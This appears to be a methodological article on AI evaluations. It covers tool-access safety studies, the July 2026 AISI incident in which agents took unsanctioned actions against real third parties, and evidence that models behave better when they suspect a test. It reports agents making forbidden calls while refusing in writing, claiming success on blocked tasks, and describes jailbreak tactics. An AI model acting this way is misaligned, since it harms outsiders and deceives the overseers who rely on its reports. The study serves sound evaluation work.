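Anthropic recommends two settings for each task: a guaranteed amount of memory and processor capacity, and a higher limit at which the system stops the container. It advises evaluators to choose them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on leaderboards for such benchmarks unless the setups are documented and match. It has also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured this.

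Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to reset its limits on time, memory and processor capacity, first running the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then choosing limits that did not affect the final scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors occur because models refuse a task or exceed their output limit.

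## Varying tool access in safety tests

A model that can read patient records or transfer money can do harm through its actions as well as its text, even while it writes a refusal. Testing refusals only in a chat therefore doesn't show whether the model avoids harmful actions when it has tools. Three studies from 2026 used simulated tools, and all found that a written refusal is a poor guide to what the model does. But only one of them compared the same requests with and without tools, and that comparison has serious flaws.

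### Refusals that accompany forbidden calls

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each model worked as an assistant in six settings, such as a drug trial, a school and a law firm, with four or five simulated tools and a set of invented personal records. In each setting, seven requests were for data the model was not allowed to access. Most of these used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, for example by posing as a senior official or inventing an emergency. One asked for the data directly. Two more requests in each setting were for permitted data.

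The opening instructions came in three versions. The neutral version told the model to use the available tools to help the user. The safety version also told it to check whether each action was authorised before calling a tool. The third version told it to call tools proactively and use all of them. Each request also came in two wordings and ran three times at a temperature of 0.3 under three kinds of monitoring, which produced 17,420 usable attempts.

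Cartagena and Teixeira call an attempt tool-call safe if the model makes no forbidden call. They call it text-safe if the model's final message contains a refusal and none of the planted personal data. Two more measures combine these:

gap = text-safe, but not tool-call safe

leak = not tool-call safe, and personal data in the final message

Code determines all four. It detected refusals by their wording and missed some, but its results matched a grader model's 97.1% of the time. The table gives the results for the forbidden requests as percentages of attempts.

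| Model | Tool-call safe: neutral | Safety | Use tools | Gap: neutral | Safety | Use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

Adding or replacing three sentences in the instructions changed the share of safe attempts by 21 to 57 percentage points, even though the tools stayed the same. Therefore, two safety tests with the same tools are not comparable if only one prompt encourages the model to use them.

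Most forbidden calls came without a refusal. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call in 16% of attempts, made one but refused in writing in 28%, and made one and revealed personal data in 54%. A low gap rate can also mean that the model rarely refuses, so it does not by itself show that the model is safe.

The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more informative. Under the instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 attempts and also made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%), the highest share in the study. Claude's share under the same instructions was 7.2%. Under the safety instructions, the share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

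The tool calls that carry out the forbidden action come before the model's refusal, not "simultaneously" with it as the abstract states, because the code scores only the message that the model writes after its last call. A model that looks up a patient's file, notices that it is confidential and declines to share it therefore counts as a gap. The lookup may still breach the patient's privacy, but that is a different failure from sending the file to a stranger and claiming to have refused. An evaluator has to read the trajectories to tell these cases apart.

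Cartagena and Teixeira gave the models tools in every attempt, so their study can't establish its subtitle's claim that text safety "does not transfer" to tool calls. To test transfer, they would have had to send the same requests to the same models without tools and check whether the models that refused in chat made forbidden calls when they had tools. Their results do show that a monitor that reads only an agent's final message will miss many forbidden calls.

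### When a model calls its tools less often

DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model that became safer when the instructions encouraged tool use, with its share of safe attempts rising from 21% to 50%. The next table shows why. Its second row is calculated from the published figures.

| DeepSeek V3.2, forbidden requests | Neutral instructions | Instructions to use tools |
|---|---|---|
| Made no tool call at all | 7% | 35% |
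| Made calls, none of them forbidden | 13% | 14% |
| Safe attempts in total | 21% | 50% |
| Safe share of attempts with at least one call | 14% | 22% |
| Average number of calls | 3.4 | 1.8 |

(The first column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) An attempt with no tool calls automatically counts as tool-call safe. A 28-point increase in such attempts accounts for almost all of the 29-point rise in tool-call safety. When DeepSeek used its tools, it made a forbidden call about 86% of the time under the neutral instructions and 78% under the encouraging ones. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why encouragement made it call tools less.

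The 50% total estimates how often this agent would leave the forbidden records alone under those instructions, but it doesn't show whether the model can distinguish forbidden calls from permitted ones. If a later version of the model calls tools more readily, or the hospital rewrites its instructions, the 35% of attempts that were safe because nothing happened could disappear. The 22% figure is a rough guide to the safety rate that would remain.

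The safety rate among attempts with a tool call can also mislead. Suppose model A receives 100 forbidden requests. It refuses 90 without calling a tool, makes a forbidden call on eight and makes only permitted calls on two. It is safe in 92% of all attempts but in only 20% of attempts with a call. Model B calls tools on all 100 requests and makes forbidden calls on 70, so it is safe in 30% of attempts by either measure. B looks safer among attempts with a call only because that measure excludes A's 90 refusals.

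Cartagena and Teixeira probably judge Claude too harshly when they attribute its lead mainly to avoiding tools rather than to better judgement. Under neutral instructions, Claude was safe in 80% of attempts, but in only 24% of those in which it called a tool. The requests were for forbidden data, though, and a careful assistant should refuse such requests without calling a tool.

Permitted requests can help show whether a model has good judgement or avoids tools in general, because a model that avoids tools will also fail to fetch permitted data. Cartagena and Teixeira report that Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 attempts at permitted requests, and that DeepSeek made them in 14.2% of attempts. They don't report how often the models completed these requests, so either explanation could still account for Claude's caution. A safety test with tools therefore needs to report at least the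 share of safe attempts overall, the share of safe attempts among those with a tool call, and the success rate on harmless requests that require the same tools. The success rate serves the same purpose as the rule in the government institutes' joint exercise that an agent can't pass by refusing everything.

### A simulated bank with and without tools

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) compared the same requests with and without tools. They built a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger payments to get around it. They generated 50 requests of each of five kinds. One kind was a baseline. The others described a transfer as an internal adjustment (ambiguity), required arithmetic first (complexity), claimed special authority (authority) or described an emergency (utility).

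Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, two older open-weight models, received every request in three conditions. In the first, they had no tools. In the second, they had a transfer tool, but the software blocked forbidden transfers. In the third, the software let forbidden transfers through and recorded them. The 250 requests, three conditions and two models make 1,500 attempts, which the abstract calls "scenarios".

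The table gives the share of attempts with a violation. With tools, a violation is a forbidden transfer, whether or not the software blocked it. Without tools, a violation is written advice that breaks the bank's policy. Llama produced no such advice.

| Kind of request | Llama, with tools | Mistral, no tools | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | None reported | 0% |
| Ambiguity | 85% | None reported | 76% |
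| Complexity | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Authority | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Utility | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that tool access makes models less safe. Part of the increase in violations follows from the test design, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such violations are "not applicable by design" in the condition without tools. But they later describe a rise from 0% to 85% as if the 0% reflected safe behavior, though a model with no safety training would also score 0% in that condition.

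Suppose a safety test checks whether a model obeys a $1,000 limit on transfers. Comparing forbidden transfers made with a payment tool to bad advice given without one compares different kinds of behaviour. In a chat, the model may decline only because it has no way to move money, and the evaluator will count that as compliance. A fairer control would have the model make the same decision in both conditions. Without the tool, for example, it could write a payment order that a clerk will carry out exactly as written. The limit then applies to both the order and the tool call, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the tool.

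The abstract also states that both models complied perfectly without tools. The results contradict this for Mistral, which gave advice that violated the policy in 18% of the complexity and utility requests. Its violation rate in the utility group was also 18% with tools, so there is no sign that the tool made a difference there.

The third weakness is the assumption that temperature 0 removes all randomness. Yu and colleagues ran each request once per condition and attributed any difference to the condition. In their own example, a request to move $2,000, the model made two transfers of $1,000 where the software allowed violations but a single transfer of $2,000 where the software blocked them. The model had no information about which condition it was in until it made a call, so the first call should have been the same in both. Either the outputs varied at temperature 0, or the conditions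 differed in some way the paper doesn't describe. Since models can also switch between refusing and complying at temperature 0, a single pair of attempts can't show that the tool changed the outcome.

The figures with tools are also less precise than reported. Each appears to combine results from the same 50 requests in two conditions, and two attempts at one request are not independent. With 50 independent requests, a rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 10 points, compared with the 6.4 that Yu and colleagues report.

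The results for Llama are still informative. Without tools, it wrote nothing against the policy in 250 attempts, while with tools it broke the limit in 63% of even the baseline requests. Randomness at temperature 0 is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. The experiment shows that Llama's written answers did not predict how it would use a transfer tool, but it cannot separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of changing what counts as a violation.

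### Attempted and completed violations

An agent attempts a violation when it makes a forbidden tool call, and completes one when the call takes effect. If a bank's software blocks every transfer above $1,000, the completed rate for such transfers is zero even if the agent tries to make one every day. The completed rate measures the model together with the bank's controls, so it is the rate to use for estimating the bank's losses. The attempted rate comes closer to measuring the model alone, and it matters if the controls have a gap or another company uses the same model without them.

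Yu and colleagues tried to measure the difference. For Llama's complexity requests, they report an attempted rate of 82% and a completed rate of 41%, and conclude that outside controls stopped about half of the violations. But the completed rate comes from the condition in which the software allowed every violation, so attempted transfers should have gone through and the two rates should be about equal.

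The gap between attempted and completed violations may not exist, because the completed rate may have been calculated with the wrong denominator. There were 50 complexity requests, and 41 violations in 50 attempts is exactly 82%. Dividing the same 41 completed violations by the 100 attempts across both conditions with tools would give 41%, and the paper does give a sample size of 100 for this comparison.

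An evaluator can avoid this problem by logging whether each call was forbidden and whether it took effect. Both rates then come from the same attempts and have the same denominator.

Comparing attempts with and without blocking is harder, because the first blocked call changes what the model reads next. Cartagena and Teixeira compared attempts where software blocked forbidden calls with attempts where it didn't. They found no detectable deterrent effect in any of the six models, but their measure could hardly have found one. An attempt stops being tool-call safe at the first forbidden call, and a model has to make a forbidden call before it learns that the software blocks them. To test for deterrence, they would have had to count forbidden calls after the first. They mention preliminary signs that models differ a lot in what they do after a blocked call. Some stopped, others tried again through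 another tool, and a few reported success on a task that the software had prevented.

Blocking reduced leaks under the neutral instructions by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. This is unsurprising because the same software removed personal data from the tool results before the model saw them.

Even an attempted violation doesn't always reveal what the model was trying to do. In one attempt, Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it and resolved not to bypass any security measures. It then called a tool to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the tool's access controls would decide whether the user was entitled to them. Software blocked the calls. Relying on a tool's access controls is defensible when the tool checks permissions, but it exposes the passwords when the tool doesn't. An evaluator should match the test's access controls to those of the real product,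 and state in the tool description whether the tool checks permissions if the real product's description includes this.

### Which requests lead to a call

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, kept the tool the same and changed the request. They gave seven open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a tool that returns the text of a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests from a public test set came with the address of a relevant page, and the models decided whether to fetch it. The tool always returned a saved copy of the page, and all attempts ran at temperature 0.

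On average, the models fetched the page for 62% of the harmful requests, compared with 95–100% of requests to summarise the same page. A safety warning in the instructions combined with a more restrictive tool description reduced the average fetch rate for six of the models from 57% to 43%. The rate fell by 36 percentage points for Hermes 3 but rose by 2 for Qwen2.5-7B, with the other four models between these extremes.

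Nawal and colleagues graded the model's response whether or not it had used the tool. This mattered most for Mistral-7B, which fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests. Every one of those attempts ended in a harmful response, so an evaluator who counted only harmful responses that followed a tool call would have reported a rate of 7.8%. But Mistral-7B also answered many requests from memory, and its responses were harmful in 67.2% of all attempts. For the other six models, counting harmful answers without a call added only about 3 percentage points on average.

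Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses in 60% of attempts where it fetched the page and in none where it didn't. This difference doesn't show how much harm the tool caused. The web pages may have supplied missing details, or the model may have fetched pages only for requests it would have fulfilled anyway. To separate these explanations, the evaluator has to resend the same requests without the tool.

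The main experiment used a factorial design, which tests every combination of several factors. Nawal and colleagues divided each request into a topic (such as a controlled drug), an operation (explain how to produce it) and a detail (step by step). GPT-4o then wrote eight versions of the request, one for each combination of keeping or changing the three parts. A changed topic or operation was replaced by something neutral, and a changed detail was removed. This was possible for 147 of the 296 requests. The table shows how often the seven models called the tool on average.

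| Parts of the harmful request kept | Called the tool |
|---|---|
| None | 86.3% |
| Topic | 84.8% |
| Detail | 83.3% |
| Topic and detail | 81.6% |
| Operation | 74.0% |
| Operation and detail | 70.6% |
| Topic and operation | 66.3% |
| All three | 48.8% |

The four versions without the operation average 84.0 and the four with it average 64.9, so the effect of the operation is about 19 points. The same calculation gives 8 points for the topic and 7 for the detail.

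These averages understate how much each part matters in a complete harmful request, because the parts reinforce one another. With all three present, the models called the tool 48.8% of the time. Replacing only the operation raised this by 33 points, to 81.6%. Replacing only the topic raised it by 22 points, and removing only the detail raised it by about 18. An experiment that changed one part of the original requests at a time would have produced these larger numbers, but would not have shown that the operation changes the rate by only 12 points when the rest of the request is neutral.

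The operation's effect varied from 40 points for Llama 3.2 3B to −6 for Mistral-7B, which rarely used the tool at all in this experiment. It was also the largest of the three effects in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 23 to 51 points.

But changing the operation often makes the request harmless. For example, a model behaves correctly if it fetches the page when asked to describe a drug but not when asked how to produce it. Nawal and colleagues therefore say that the 19 points measure sensitivity to the operation as they constructed it, and that they can't separate the effect of its harmfulness from that of its wording. The rewriting was also imperfect. A second model checked 134 of the divided requests and accepted all three parts in only 86, but the effects were almost the same on those 86.

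In a safety test, the choice of requests can therefore change the rate of tool calls as much as changing the tools would. Requests that merely mention dangerous topics will produce many more calls than requests for dangerous instructions, and the extra calls aren't evidence that the model is less safe.

### Whether written refusals carry over to tool calls

In the same study, when a model fetched the page for a harmful request, it also refused in writing in the same turn 33.6% of the time. The share ranged from 0% for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo. This looks like the gap that Cartagena and Teixeira measured, but it is a milder failure because reading a public web page does no damage. An agent that reads a page about explosives and then declines to help has behaved acceptably, whereas one that opens a confidential medical file may already have broken the law.

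Nawal and colleagues also tested whether training a model to refuse in writing makes it more careful with tools. They trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers, none of which involved a tool. After training, the share of harmful requests for which the model fetched a page fell by 20 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 55 for Hermes 3 and 62 for Mistral Nemo. All three still fetched the page for at least 95% of the harmless summary requests.

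In the other four models, the training damaged ordinary tool use. Two stopped fetching pages for harmless requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and one fetched pages for only 81% of the summaries. A lower rate of harmful calls in these models is therefore weak evidence of safety. One training run per model is too few to tell how often such training succeeds, but the three successes show that written refusals can carry over to tool calls. An evaluator still can't assume that they will, and has to test the model with the tools it will have.

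### Live internet access in AISI's July 2026 runs

All three studies used simulated tools, so the models could not expose a real patient or empty a real account. Simulated tools also return the same results in every attempt. But they leave out things that might change a model's behaviour, such as login screens and error messages, and a capable model may notice that the records are invented. Live tools avoid these problems, but a model using them could cause real harm.

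The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

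Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of Sol's 35 (3%). The rates don't give a precise comparison of the two models because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and what one agent did affected some later runs.

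The runs also don't show what internet access contributed, because AISI didn't vary it. An agent without internet access couldn't have acted against outsiders, so a comparison with offline runs would have had the same flaw as the simulated bank. The task also played a part, because in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. However, AISI saw similar behaviour in runs without this mistake. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against third parties. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

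The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a test and detailed limits on what agents can reach over the network. It will also require a specific reason for each decision to allow internet access. An evaluator whose test needs only software downloads or documentation can permit those sites and simulate everything else.

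### When the model suspects a simulation

Researchers at AISI later recreated the situation with simulated tools and no internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) let each model continue the task from a summary of earlier work, and separately asked it whether continuing would harm real people. Six of the seven models often continued in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The size of this mismatch depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the person affected was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in three models.

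Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result.

A model that suspects it is being tested can distort a safety test in either direction. It may look less safe than it is if it believes nobody will get hurt and does things it would avoid in real life, or it may behave better than usual because it believes evaluators are checking its conduct. Claude Opus 5.5 never went ahead with the harmful action in the simulation, but it mentioned more often in its reasoning that this might be a test of its alignment, and the researchers think this may partly explain its good result.

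The July incident is a strong argument against dismissing bad behaviour just because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5 had described real people on the live internet as simulated, and it often gave invalid reasons for believing so. The same mistaken belief could therefore accompany harmful actions outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model writes that it may be in one.

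Good behaviour in a simulation calls for more caution than bad behaviour, because the agent may suspect a test. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 8 of 100 simulated attempts. In 80 attempts, its reasoning mentions that this may be a test, and it misbehaves in two of those. It misbehaves in six of the other 20, a rate of 30%, compared with 8% overall. The two groups may differ in other ways, since some tasks look more artificial than others, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Even so, an evaluator who sees such a split should make the simulation more realistic and repeat the test before reporting the 8%.

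## Varying both settings in one experiment

Studying temperature and tool access in separate experiments works only if the two settings act independently. A code runner, for example, needs commands in an exact format. A high temperature may spoil some of those commands while doing little harm to ordinary prose. The tool would then help less at a high temperature than at a low one, and neither experiment would show this difference.

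### When the value of a tool depends on temperature

A factorial design, like the one that Nawal and colleagues used for the parts of a request, can reveal such a difference. Two temperatures and two tool conditions make four combinations, or cells. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 40% | 42% |
| With the tool | 55% | 47% |

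The tool adds 15 points at temperature 0 but only 5 at temperature 1. When the effect of one setting depends on another like this, statisticians call it an interaction. Its size is the difference between the two effects:

interaction = (47 − 42) − (55 − 40) = −10 points

Starting with the effect of temperature gives the same result. Raising the temperature adds 2 points without the tool and subtracts 8 points with it, so the difference between the two effects is again −8 − 2 = −10 points.

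An evaluator who changes one setting at a time would run only three of the cells. Starting from temperature 0 without the tool, they would find that the tool adds 15 points and the higher temperature adds 2. They would then expect both changes together to give 57%, but the actual score is 47%. If they used both settings in a product, it would score 8 points lower than with the tool at temperature 0.

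A second evaluator who started from temperature 1 with the tool would find that removing the tool reduces the score by only 5 points and that lowering the temperature raises it by 8. Both evaluators measured correctly, but the first would report a tool effect three times as large.

The tool's main effect is the average of its effects at the two temperatures, here 10 points. When the interaction is large, this average doesn't describe the tool's effect at either temperature well, so an evaluator should report the scores for all four combinations of temperature and tool access.

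Scores close to 0% or 100% need more care, because the same change in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) moves them by fewer points. A tool that raises a score from 40% to 55% multiplies the odds by 1.83. On an easier test, the same increase in the odds would raise a score from 90% to only 94%. This difference in starting scores can't explain the interaction in the table, because the tool multiplies the odds by 1.83 at temperature 0 and by only 1.22 at temperature 1.

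### How many runs an interaction needs

With n runs per cell and a standard deviation of s between runs, the difference between two cells has a variance of 2s²/n. An interaction combines four cells, so its variance is twice as large:

variance of the interaction = 4s²/n

Detecting an interaction therefore takes twice as many runs per cell as detecting a simple difference of the same size. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 2-point interaction takes 18 runs per cell instead of 9. The experiment also has four cells instead of two, so the total rises from 18 runs to 72. A 1-point interaction would take 71 runs per cell, while a 10-point interaction, as in the invented example, would take only a few.

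A factorial design takes fewer runs to estimate the main effects, because every run contributes to both of them. The main effect of the tool has a variance of s²/n, half that of a simple comparison. Five runs per cell, or 20 in total, are enough to detect a main effect of 2 points for either setting. Changing one setting at a time would take 9 runs in each of three cells, or 27 in total, and would not estimate the interaction.

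When all four cells use the same tasks, the evaluator can calculate the interaction for each task and then average over the tasks. Suppose that at temperature 0 a model solves a task in 6 of 10 attempts with the tool and 2 of 10 without it, and at temperature 1 in 5 of 10 attempts with the tool and 4 of 10 without it. The interaction for this task is (0.5 − 0.4) − (0.6 − 0.2) = −0.3. The evaluator calculates the standard error for tasks of this kind from these task-level values, as in a paired comparison of two models.

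### Preparing and scheduling the runs

UK AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments calls for a baseline and a pilot study, and a small sweep can serve as the pilot. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at each of five tasks in every cell. If the attempts vary as much as DeepSWE-preview's did, two cells have to differ by about 19 points for the sweep to detect the difference reliably. Such a sweep can show that a model's output breaks down at some temperature, that a tool crashes or that a condition costs too much, but the evaluator can't use it to pick the best of several good settings.

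Picking the best cell also inflates its score. If four cells are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the four will be about 2 points too high on average. With ten cells, it will be about 3 points too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends three sets of tasks with no overlap: two to five tasks for studying the model's behaviour by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

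A test with 40 tasks would have only 8 to 12 left for the final score, which is enough to measure only large differences. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of a set usually matters more. On a small test, an evaluator may do better to choose the cells in advance, run all of them on every task and report every result, so that no cell is reported just because it scored well by chance.

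Evaluators also have to decide which failures to repair. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, distinguishes spurious failures from real ones. Evaluators may patch a spurious failure, or fix its cause and rerun the task. They should try to reduce real failures on the development tasks, but leave alone any that remain in the final test. In a factorial design, evaluators have to apply every repair to every cell. If they fix a broken file path only in the cell where they noticed it, the effect of the repair will look like an interaction between the two settings.

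Alternating between conditions matters here too, because a change at the provider that affects only the last cell would look like an interaction. The evaluator can divide the experiment into blocks, each with one run of every cell in random order. A change between blocks then affects all cells equally.

### The cybersecurity half of the joint exercise

The third joint exercise run by the government institutes' network shows what an evaluator can learn without a factorial design. Institutes from nine jurisdictions took part. The UK led the half on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes published a blog post in July 2025 and a full report later. They kept the models anonymous because their main aim was to study testing methods.

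The cybersecurity half used two open-source models, E and F, and two sets of "capture the flag" tasks, where an agent has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking a code or exploiting a weakness in a program. Cybench has 40 tasks at a professional level. Intercode has 79 easier ones. Seah and colleagues made ten attempts at every task in each condition:

| Setting | Baseline | Variations |
|---|---|---|
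| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.0, 1.15 |
| Token limit | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| Prompt | Standard | Two with extra guidance on reasoning |
| Tools | Bash (a command line) and Python | No Bash tools, no Python tool |

The experiment changed one setting at a time and kept the rest at the baseline, except that it compared the prompts at temperature 1. This required ten conditions and 11,900 attempts per model. Testing every combination would have required 90 conditions and 107,100 attempts per model.

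The exercise gives no information about whether temperature and tools interact, but a much smaller addition would have revealed this. The institutes had already tested three of the four combinations of temperature (0.7 or 1.15) and Bash tools (with or without). Testing the fourth, temperature 1.15 without Bash, would have taken 1,190 more attempts per model.

Different institutes also varied different settings, so a difference between two institutes' computers could be mistaken for the effect of a setting. Each institute ran the baseline first to check that the setups were consistent, which reduces this risk.

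### How HiBayES works

Seah and colleagues used HiBayES, a statistical method and software package from UK AISI, to analyse all the conditions together. HiBayES is meant for grouped results, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within benchmarks, and for tests that are too expensive to repeat many times.

The analysis starts from the number of successes for each task in each condition. It assumes that the settings shift the odds of success. In simplified form, the equation for the exercise was

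ln(p/(1 − p)) = task + model + temperature + tools + prompt + tokens + model × temperature

where p is the expected chance of success. Each term on the right adds to the logarithm of the odds. A term of 0.61, for example, multiplies the odds by 1.83. The last term allows temperature to affect the two models differently. The equation has no such term for tools, so it estimates one effect of losing a tool for both models.

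Many agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. HiBayES can allow for this by giving each task its own success rate θ in each condition, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for numbers between 0 and 1:

θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

The average of the distribution is p, and φ controls how closely the success rates cluster around it. If φ is small, most of them are near 0 or 1. If p and φ are known, the best estimate of θ after k successes in n attempts is

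(k + pφ)/(n + φ)

Suppose p is 60% and φ is 5. A task with 10 successes in 10 attempts gets an estimate of 87%, and a task with 2 successes in 2 attempts gets 71%. The estimate moves further towards the average when there is less evidence. This effect, called shrinkage, keeps a few lucky attempts from having too much influence. HiBayES also applies shrinkage at higher levels, for example by moving the estimates for individual tasks towards their benchmark's average.

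A simpler version, the binomial model, gives the same success rate to all tasks with the same p. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions on 11,650 attempts at GAIA by four models. The version with the beta distribution fitted the results better, according to UK AISI's summary for general readers, also titled *HiBayES*.

Since the method is Bayesian, the analysts must also state in advance which effects they consider plausible. For the main effects, Seah and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. This amounts to 95% confidence that a setting multiplies the odds by between one seventh and seven. For the interaction between model and temperature, they halved the standard deviation, which pulls the estimate more strongly towards zero.

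The software then draws thousands of combinations of values for all the terms, favouring those that fit both the results and the prior assumptions. The middle 95% of the values drawn for a term form its credible interval. Analysts can repeat this with several versions of the equation and keep the one that should best predict new results, as measured by WAIC. In the exercise, the best version grouped tasks by benchmark. Adding a level for the subject area made the fit slightly worse.

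The benchmark had by far the largest effect on success. Model E tended to do better than Model F, but their credible intervals overlapped slightly. A higher temperature significantly reduced Model E's success and had no effect on Model F's. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect.

### Overlapping intervals

Luettgau and colleagues give a rule for comparing two models by their intervals. The models perform differently if the intervals don't overlap, and equivalently if the narrower interval lies completely inside the wider one. Partial overlap is inconclusive.

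Under the last part of the rule, two results can count as equivalent when there is too little data to tell whether they are. Suppose model A solves 600 of 1,000 tasks, with an interval of 57–63%, and model B solves 5 of 10, with an interval of about 24–76%. They count as equivalent under the rule, but B's true success rate could easily be 30%.

The first part of the rule is too strict. If two scores are 50% and 55%, each with a margin of 3 points, their intervals overlap between 52% and 53%. But the difference is 5 points with a margin of 4.2, so it is probably real. Models E and F may be an example. In the prompt tests, E averaged 67.5% on Intercode with the standard prompt, and F averaged 56.5%. The standard deviation between attempts on Intercode was never more than 5.5 points, so the 11-point gap is more than four standard errors on these tasks.

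It is safer to calculate the interval for the difference itself, which HiBayES can also produce. To show that a setting has no practical effect, the evaluator must first choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter, such as 2 points. The whole interval must then lie between −2 and 2.

### Which model lost accuracy at high temperatures

Seah and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which model was sensitive to temperature. According to their blog post and the key findings in the full report, Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose and Model E was largely unaffected. In the report's detailed results, Model E became less accurate and Model F was largely unaffected.

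The detailed results are almost certainly right, because three separate analyses agree. HiBayES found a significant decline only for Model E. A chart of success rates shows E declining above a temperature of 0.85 and F changing less. A third analysis, which counted how many different commands the agents tried, found that E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between temperatures 0.55 and 1.15. The earlier example about choosing a temperature for Models E and F followed the blog post, so its labels should be swapped. An evaluator who relied on the blog post would have lowered the temperature for the wrong model.

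The third analysis also suggests why E's score fell. E did worst on the tasks where it made many calls but few different ones, repeating commands that had already failed. Its score fell even though the number of different commands it tried rose by about 142% as the temperature went from 0.55 to 1.15, which could have helped it find solutions.

Even with the labels corrected, the exercise doesn't show that Model F itself is less sensitive to temperature, because the two models also had different sampling cut-offs. F ran with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, while E ran with a top-p of 1 and no top-k, which amounts to no cut-off. Seah and colleagues mention the cut-offs as a likely reason for the difference between the models' results.

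A factorial design could separate the two explanations. The evaluator would run both models with and without the cut-offs at temperatures 0.55 and 1.15, for a total of eight combinations. The exercise already covered four, and the other four would take 3,160 attempts on Intercode. If E stopped losing accuracy once it had F's cut-offs, the cut-offs would explain most of the difference.

### Removing a tool that the agent can replace

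Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from removing either the Bash tools or the Python tool from the list of functions that the agent could call. However, both programs stayed installed on the machine. An agent without the Python tool could start Python from the command line, and an agent without the Bash tools could run shell commands from a Python script. Both models discovered these workarounds, so the finding doesn't show how they would perform if Bash or Python were unavailable.

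The condition therefore tested whether agents can manage without one of two overlapping ways to run code. It doesn't show how they would perform if they couldn't run code at all. Seah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest uninstalling Python or blocking shell commands issued from within it in future tests.

The prompts also still listed the removed tools, and the agents sometimes tried to call them. The researchers chose this as a harder test. Any drop in performance could therefore come from the missing tools or from the misleading prompt. A condition with a corrected prompt would have separated the two effects.

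On Intercode, removing the Python tool increased Model E's total token use by 604 million, to about 13 times the baseline, and Model F's by 372 million, to about 120 times. Over 790 attempts, that averages roughly 765,000 extra tokens per attempt for E and 471,000 for F.

The agents had enough tokens to do this because the limit was 2.5 million. With a limit of 500,000, removing the Python tool might have lowered the scores considerably, which would be an interaction between tools and token limit. Seah and colleagues could check this without running new attempts. They already estimated the baseline scores under smaller limits by counting an attempt as a success only if it used fewer tokens than the limit. The same calculation would work for the attempts without Python, as long as the agents don't behave differently when they know the limit is lower.

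An average over both models may also hide an effect on one of them. In the separate analysis of tools, Model E's success dropped most when it lost the Bash tools, while Model F's success depended little on which tool was missing. The HiBayES equation had no term for this difference between the models. The report's conclusion that more tools appear to improve performance may well be correct, but it is stronger than the statistical result supports.

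### Effects that the tests could have missed

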